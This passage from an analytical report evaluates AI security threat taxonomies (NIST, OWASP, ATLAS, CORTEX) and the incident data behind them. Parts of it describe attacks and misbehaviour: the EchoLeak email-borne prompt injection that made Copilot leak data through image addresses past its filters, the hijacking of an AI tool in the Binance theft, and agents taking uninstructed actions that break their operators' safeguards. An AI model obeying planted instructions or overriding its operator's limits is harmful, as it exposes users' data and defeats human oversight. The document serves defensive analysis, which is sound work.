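In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA defined this kind of event as a control incident in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. A control incident occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or safeguards its operator has set. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it, so actions an agent takes because of a prompt injection or an intentional backdoor count as instructed.

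The definition therefore begins roughly where the attack taxonomies stop, a boundary that is clear in principle but harder to apply during an investigation. Suppose the clinic's assistant sends a patient's records to an unknown number, against the clinic's rules. This is an attack if the assistant was following an instruction in a letter, but it may be a control incident if nobody told it to send them. The message log looks the same in both cases, so staff have to stop the damage before they know which it was.

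A list of entry points is also less useful when the problem starts inside the system, because the harm then depends on what the agent can reach. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend giving agents only the access they need, restricting their network connections to an approved list where possible, and preparing ways to stop them quickly. They advise developers to expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in the security settings.

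NCC Group's rule, which limits a model to what its least trusted source may see, gives only partial protection here. If every source were trustworthy, the rule would allow full access even to a model that acted without instructions.

### Could a list ever be complete?

In June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof by Apostol Vassilev, the lead author of its taxonomy, about the limits of AI security. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) concludes that for any finite set of guardrails (the rules and filters meant to block forbidden requests), some prompt will get past them. His argument adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no consistent, finite set of rules of a certain kind can prove every truth of arithmetic.

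The argument starts from the set of prompts that a policy should block. This set is infinite, because an attacker can always lengthen a malicious prompt with harmless text. Now choose a large number n and consider this statement about a prompt x:

T(x): every program that outputs x is longer than n bits

There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so T(x) must be true for infinitely many of the forbidden prompts. Suppose a checker could prove it for one of them. A short program could then search through all prompts and proofs until it found that x, and output it. The search program needs a fixed number of bits, c, plus enough to write down n:

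length ≈ c + log₂ n

With c = 10,000 and n = 1,000,000, that is about 10,020 bits. A program far shorter than n bits would have output x, which contradicts T(x). The checker therefore cannot prove T(x) for any of these prompts, although T(x) is true for infinitely many.

However, this unprovable statement is about the length of programs, not whether a prompt is harmful. A guardrail can block a prompt without knowing the shortest program that outputs it. For example, a guardrail that refused every request would stop every malicious prompt, though it would be useless. The published steps omit a further assumption needed to get from the unprovable statement to a prompt that defeats the guardrails.

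Other evidence supports the practical conclusion better. Contestants in the hijacking competition described earlier defeated every model they tried. Testing every possible prompt is also infeasible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ different 20-token prompts. Vassilev recommends constantly searching for new attacks, regularly updating the guardrails, and planning how to limit the damage when a guardrail fails. The aim is to make a successful attack require more resources than attackers have. He also points out that the proof doesn't show attackers how to find one.

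Even if the proof were sound, it wouldn't rule out a complete list of attack types, because it concerns individual prompts, and one category can contain infinitely many of them. "Direct prompt injection", for example, covers every malicious prompt that a user might type, including those nobody has thought of. A list is easy to complete if its categories are broad enough, but categories as broad as "attacks on inputs" and "all other attacks" wouldn't be useful.

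A list detailed enough to be useful is harder to complete than a more general one, because engineers keep adding features and processing steps that can be attacked. Planting instructions in retrieved documents became a distinct threat only when models began to retrieve documents, and the quantisation attack works only if someone compresses the model. This has been the pattern so far, but it may not continue.

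The clinic can list the ways into its own system much more completely. Its engineers chose the microphone, the camera, the records search and the update service, and they can check the list against the wiring and the software settings. They can know that the microphone is there, who can speak into it and what the assistant can do in response, even though they can't know everything that someone might send through it.

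## Do the categories sort attacks consistently and match real attacks?

One analyst chose every category in the clinic's table of threats. Howard and Longstaff require a taxonomy to be repeatable, so a second analyst should mostly choose the same categories, but few studies have tested this for attacks on AI. Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the categories match real attacks, because analysts can agree on how to sort attacks that nobody carries out.

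### Do two people choose the same category?

Researchers usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa (κ), which corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) ÷ (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the share of cases on which they agree and Pₑ is the share expected by chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and a κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most for rare categories. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a study of how organisations and governments respond to AI incidents, two annotators labelled 300 records. They agreed on 97% of records about whether the response involved protection against conflicts of interest, nearly always that it did not. Both applied the label to only one record and they disagreed on nine others, so κ was only 0.17. For interventions by courts and police, raw agreement was also 97%,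 but κ was 0.91.

For attacks on AI, the best evidence comes from Truong-Le and colleagues, who assign each attack to one of eight classes. Their two coders independently reviewed the same 98 sources and chose the same class for 78.6% of the 159 attacks that both had found and classified (κ = 0.75). This is good agreement, given that some classes are hard to tell apart. For example, malicious instructions in a software tool's description look like prompt injection, but under the coding rules they count as an attack on the tool's interface.

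The coders agreed much less about which attacks the sources contained. One listed 280 and the other 251. Of the 367 different attacks they listed between them, only 164 were on both lists. Both coders listed about 125 attacks, or 34% of the 367, under the same class. Part of the gap probably arose because one coder recorded two attacks where the other recorded one. Even so, two teams that apply this taxonomy to the same papers could report quite different totals. The coders also agreed only 41% of the time on which part of a system a safeguard protects (κ = 0.37).

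*Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) tested a taxonomy for reporting AI security incidents, which the standards body ETSI has since chosen as the basis for a reporting standard. Three people labelled five incidents, and the researchers measured agreement with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of labels two coders share by the number of distinct labels they used in total. If one coder chooses A, B and C and another chooses B, C and D, the index is 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5. The human coders averaged 0.71, while ChatGPT scored about 0.55. Five incidents are too few for a firm estimate, and the index doesn't correct for chance agreement.

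None of these studies tested ATLAS or NIST's index. The nearest evidence for ATLAS comes from ordinary cyberattacks, which analysts label with its parent catalogue, ATT&CK. In *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports* (2026), annotators labelled 2,076 sentences from 83 reports of break-ins and reached an average κ of 0.68 across 114 techniques. Agreement was below the study's quality threshold of 0.7 for 49 of those techniques. In *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities* (2026), annotators only judged whether existing labels were correct, an easier task, but their weighted κ was no higher, at 0.67. ATLAS is newer and its techniques are less familiar, so there is little reason to expect better agreement on it.

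### When language models do the labelling

In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) describe how three language models sorted the 6,639 incidents behind OWASP's latest ranking. Both authors help lead the OWASP list and are unusually frank about its weaknesses.

The models chose among 20 candidate categories, and their accuracy varied widely. When they labelled an incident as prompt injection, they were right 93% of the time. This fell to 31% for hidden context exposure and 13% for weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, partly because they confused the latter with poisoning. Attackers often extract a model's hidden instructions to write a better injection, so a single incident can involve both hidden context exposure and prompt injection.

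Some categories overlap so much that better models wouldn't help sort attacks consistently. A deepfake video that spreads a political lie can correctly be labelled as misinformation (its content), an abuse of AI as a weapon (its intention), or an attack through images and sound (its medium).

One person labeled 1,200 of the incidents without seeing the models' answers, and disagreed with the models' consensus on 75% of them. After seeing the models' votes, the reviewer still overruled the consensus on 553 incidents but switched to it on roughly 350 others. With a single reviewer, nobody can tell how many of these switches corrected mistakes and how many were deference to the models. The sample also had a different mix of categories from the full collection, so 75% isn't the disagreement rate for all 6,639 incidents.

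Lambros and Wilson tried the method on 46 agent incidents that another OWASP group had collected and labelled. The models reproduced only 26% of the labels. The classifier behind the ranking also put every incident in some category, although about 38% of the checked sample belonged in none. Many of those were real harms from AI, such as biased hiring software, but involved no flaw in a language model.

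### "Real attackers don't compute gradients"

Much of the research on evasion assumes an attacker who calculates gradients. In their 2022 position paper "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients", Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argued that attackers instead choose the easiest method that works, and supported this with case studies from industry. One case study examined phishing pages that had got past a commercial detector through simple tricks such as blurring or cropping a company's logo. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), the team could not identify any attacker who had used gradients in the real world.

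The reasons are clearest for network intrusion detectors. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) explains that an outsider can't see a deployed detector's gradients and usually can't query it. The features of network traffic also depend on one another, so an attacker can't alter each one freely. But the paper repeats the 2022 finding without a new search for counterexamples, and the lightweight defence it proposes looks better if gradient attacks are rare.

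ATLAS case studies give the slogan some support. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real-world attacks, most of them from ATLAS. Academics carried out some of these without malice, occasionally against working products. Others would not have achieved a real attacker's goal. The demonstrations against Palo Alto Networks' detector and Proofpoint's email filter, described earlier, have the same problem.

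More recent records show the same pattern. Huwyler (2025), in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, sorted 133 incidents that the AI Incident Database recorded between 30 May and 17 November 2025. He classed 81 as misuse, 36 as unreliable outputs and 7 as supply chain problems. The remaining 9 fall into his other six categories, so his "adversarial" category, which includes evasion, accounts for at most 7% of the total. Prompt injection has no separate count because he files it under misuse, along with deepfakes.

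The slogan has held up fairly well as a description of documented attacks, but it is less reassuring than it was in 2022 because an attacker can now hijack a language model with an ordinary English sentence. Attackers can also use gradients indirectly, for example by copying into a chatbot a published character string that researchers needed gradients to find. An investigator who discovers a strange input may never learn how the attacker made it.

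### Counting incidents by component

Many databases could be used to study whether attackers prefer language, speech or vision systems, but they agree very little on what to count. In July 2026, Bieringer and colleagues reported more than 16,600 entries in the OECD's incident monitor, more than 1,500 in the AI Incident Database and 31 case studies in ATLAS. They also reported more than 1,500 entries in the AI Vulnerability Database, although Krawczyk and colleagues had counted only 50 on its website earlier that year. Bieringer and colleagues don't break down any of these totals by component.

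Two other counts of attacks by target are unreliable. Krawczyk and colleagues cite an analysis of 500 attacks in an ATLAS dataset, of which 53.6% targeted the model, 35.2% the data and 11.2% deployment. ATLAS has far too few case studies for these to be 500 documented incidents. They also cite a study of 89 attack scenarios in which convolutional networks were among the most common targets. These may not all be vision systems, because Foundjem and colleagues, who report a similar result, included the language model GPT-2 in that group.

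The table shows how far the available records go.

| Component | What the records contain | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 6,639 incidents in OWASP's collection, 2,394 of which the labelling models placed outside all its categories | 95% come from vulnerability databases, which record flaws whether or not anyone exploited them |
| Vision | No total. ID.me found over 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks in half a year, and a survey of 139 practitioners found two possible cases of evasion involving self-driving vehicles | One company's attempts may count as 80,000 attacks or as one incident |
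| Speech | No total | Cloned voices usually appear as deepfakes, whose targets are people |
| Other data, such as network traffic and program files | No total. ATLAS has several cases, including the poisoned ransomware samples on VirusTotal | They belong to none of the three components |

The last row fits poorly in a taxonomy based on language, speech and vision. Criminals have an obvious reason to evade virus scanners and fraud detectors, and many of these systems process none of the three.

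The large number for language doesn't show that language models are the most attacked. An incident enters a database only if someone notices it, recognises that it involves AI and reports it:

recorded = actual × P(noticed) × P(recognised) × P(reported)

Suppose criminals carry out 100 attacks on chatbots and 100 on speech recognisers. If the three probabilities are 50%, 80% and 50% for chatbots, the database will contain about 20 of those attacks. If they are 10%, 20% and 50% for speech recognisers, it will contain about one. These figures are invented, but it is plausible that attacks on chatbots are recorded more often, because a chatbot leaves a written conversation that anyone can read and share, whereas an odd transcript from a speech recogniser looks like an ordinary mistake.

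Incident databases are also biased by their sources. Bieringer and colleagues found that most rely on press reports, which cover public scandals more than quiet thefts. The researchers expect this to change when laws such as the EU's AI Act make reporting compulsory. New threats are also slow to appear in incident data. OWASP's experts ranked poisoning of an agent's memory fourth among the 20 candidates, but it came sixteenth in the data.

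### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, a well-documented flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how much a single label leaves out. Aim Labs, the research team of Aim Security, disclosed it in June 2025. An attacker sent an employee an email containing instructions for the assistant. The employee didn't have to click on anything. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot looked up the email along with their other documents and followed the instructions. It then leaked private information through the web address of an image, the route described earlier under improper output handling.

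EchoLeak fits best under indirect prompt injection. In NIST's taxonomy it would be .015, with a privacy goal, and the attack required no gradients. But this label covers only the first part of the attack, which also had to get past a filter for malicious instructions, a rule that removed outside links, and a restriction on where images could come from. OWASP's list covers more of the attack because EchoLeak also fits sensitive information disclosure and improper output handling. The additional labels are useful to an engineer, who could stop the leak by fixing the image loading even if the model remained open to injection. A taxonomy that allows only one label per incident would lose this information.

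EchoLeak also shows why we can't count crimes by counting vulnerability records. The main public database lists it as CVE-2025-32711, but Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it knew of no affected customers, so it should not be counted as a crime.

### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea (The Record, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, November 2026). According to the exchange's own investigation, which Futurism covered in November, the preparation took months and included sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

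The theft described as "hijacking" could fall into several categories. If the attackers steered the tool with planted text, it would be goal hijack in OWASP's list for agents. If they gave the tool orders through a stolen employee account, it would be identity and privilege abuse, and the model would have done what an apparently authorised user asked. The remedy for the first is to limit which material the tool treats as instructions, and the remedy for the second is to protect accounts better.

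ATLAS and ATT&CK together fit the theft best, since they describe an operation step by step and include the deception of people. A scheme limited to attacks on models would cover only the late steps of the theft and leave out the job interviews.

Neither a category nor even a complete list of steps would show whether the hijacked AI tool was essential or only saved the thieves some time. The security executive Ori Segal, in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (November 2026), argued that the tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. If he is right, calling the whole $6.3 billion a loss from an AI attack would be misleading.

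### Which threat should come first?

A security team that can fund only three improvements needs to know which threats are worst. *CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) cites Hamon and colleagues' complaint that ATLAS describes threats well but doesn't rank them or weigh their impact. NIST's index doesn't rank them either.

OWASP ranks its categories, but the order is less certain than it looks. Three-quarters of the ranking's weight comes from a vote by only about 29 experts. Lambros and Wilson compared the expert ranking with one based on incidents and found a weighted κ of 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57, which is compatible with no agreement beyond chance. When they combined the two rankings 16,000 times, allowing for the uncertainty in each, prompt injection and sensitive information disclosure were consistently near the top, but which came first depended on how the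 rankings were combined. The last four entries, numbered seven to ten in the published list, were too close to separate.

Lambros and Wilson call the ranking robust because replacing the classifier with four "frontier" models didn't improve it. But three of the four had already labelled the incidents, and all four were well behind the best models available by August 2026.

CORTEX tries to give each threat a score instead of a place in a list. It has 29 groups of vulnerabilities, and it starts from likelihood (L) and impact (I), each on a scale up to 5. Scaled so that the largest possible product is 1, the formula is

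U = 1 − e^(−3 × L × I ÷ 25)

The total score adds five ratings of the system and its setting: how sensitive its use is (C), how strictly it is regulated (G), how exposed its technology is (T), how exposed its surroundings are (E), and how much risk remains after safeguards (R):

score = 0.35U + 0.15C + 0.15G + 0.10T + 0.10E + 0.15R

In the published example of a public chatbot, the five ratings are the same for every threat and add 0.4375 to each score. Prompt injection has a likelihood of 5 and an impact of 4, so U is 0.909 and the score is 0.756. Five other groups, including poisoned training data and leaks of personal information, get the same score, so the scores don't help a team choose among the six.

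The formula also gives a threat with a likelihood of zero a score of 0.438. With the default ratings for a medical diagnosis tool, that threat would score 0.5625, which CORTEX calls a "moderate" risk. U dampens the most serious risks, although Muhammad and colleagues say it amplifies them. Raising L × I from 0 to 5 adds 0.451 to U, while raising it from 20 to 25 adds only 0.041. If the five ratings are the same for every threat, the formula ranks threats in the same order as L × I, so the clinic's ranking wouldn't change. CORTEX could be more useful for comparing the clinic's assistant with other systems, such as its appointment software.

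Muhammad and colleagues tested the scheme by repeatedly varying its inputs slightly and recalculating the scores. The results stayed close to the original scores, but validating the scheme would require comparing the scores with actual losses, later incidents or the judgements of independent assessors. The likelihoods are based on how often incidents appear in the AI Incident Database, so they reflect its reporting bias. The researchers report sorting more than 1,200 incidents, but the counts in their table add up to 624.

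Huwyler proposes to rank threats by money. His November 2025 taxonomy has nine categories containing 53 threats, and connects each category to the kinds of loss it can cause: confidentiality, integrity, availability, legal costs and reputation. An organisation turns a threat into a specific scenario, estimates how often it would happen and what each occurrence would cost, and then simulates thousands of possible years. The loss in one simulated year is

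S = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N

where N is the number of incidents that year and each X is the cost of one. If the clinic expected one leak every five years at an average cost of $50,000, its expected loss would be $10,000 a year. In most years it would lose nothing, so it might prefer to plan for an amount that losses exceed in only 5% of simulated years.

This is more useful to a manager than a score of 0.756, but only if the estimates are accurate. One theft like Binance's would overwhelm an average based on hundreds of small incidents. Huwyler supports the taxonomy by noting that all 133 incidents fitted one of the nine categories, but broad categories make that easy, and 61% of the incidents went into misuse alone. He reports no second coder and no comparison between predicted and actual losses. He is also inconsistent about the results, naming unreliable outputs and bias as the most common failures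 in his methods section but putting misuse far ahead in his results. Neither scheme has yet been shown to predict which threats will do the most harm.

### Does it matter if categories overlap?

Defenders of the taxonomies can reply that their main purpose is to provide shared terms, not rankings. A hospital in Spain and a bank in Canada can exchange warnings about indirect prompt injection as long as both know what the term means, even if the attack also counts as a privacy violation. On this view, NIST's duplicate entries are a minor inconvenience.

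The reply is convincing when people use categories to find attacks. If EchoLeak is labelled as both prompt injection and information disclosure, an engineer who searches for either will find it. The reply is weaker when people use categories to count attacks, because EchoLeak would appear in two totals. Bieringer and colleagues handle some of this complexity by recording vulnerabilities separately from incidents, since one flaw can cause several incidents and one incident can involve several flaws.

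Overlap is also a different problem from inconsistency, because two analysts can both give EchoLeak the same two labels. If they choose different labels, a shared vocabulary becomes unreliable even for searches. At the 78.6% agreement between Truong-Le and colleagues' coders, someone searching for attacks under the classes they would have chosen would miss about one in five.

Better definitions can reduce that number but can't supply missing facts. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), a review of more than 750 incidents and two taxonomies applied to them, concludes that some uncertainty about causes and technical details is unavoidable. A database should therefore let its editors mark details as unknown. An entry for the Binance theft, for example, could record that an AI tool was hijacked and list the method as unknown until evidence establishes it.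 A scheme that requires exactly one mechanism would force the editor to guess.
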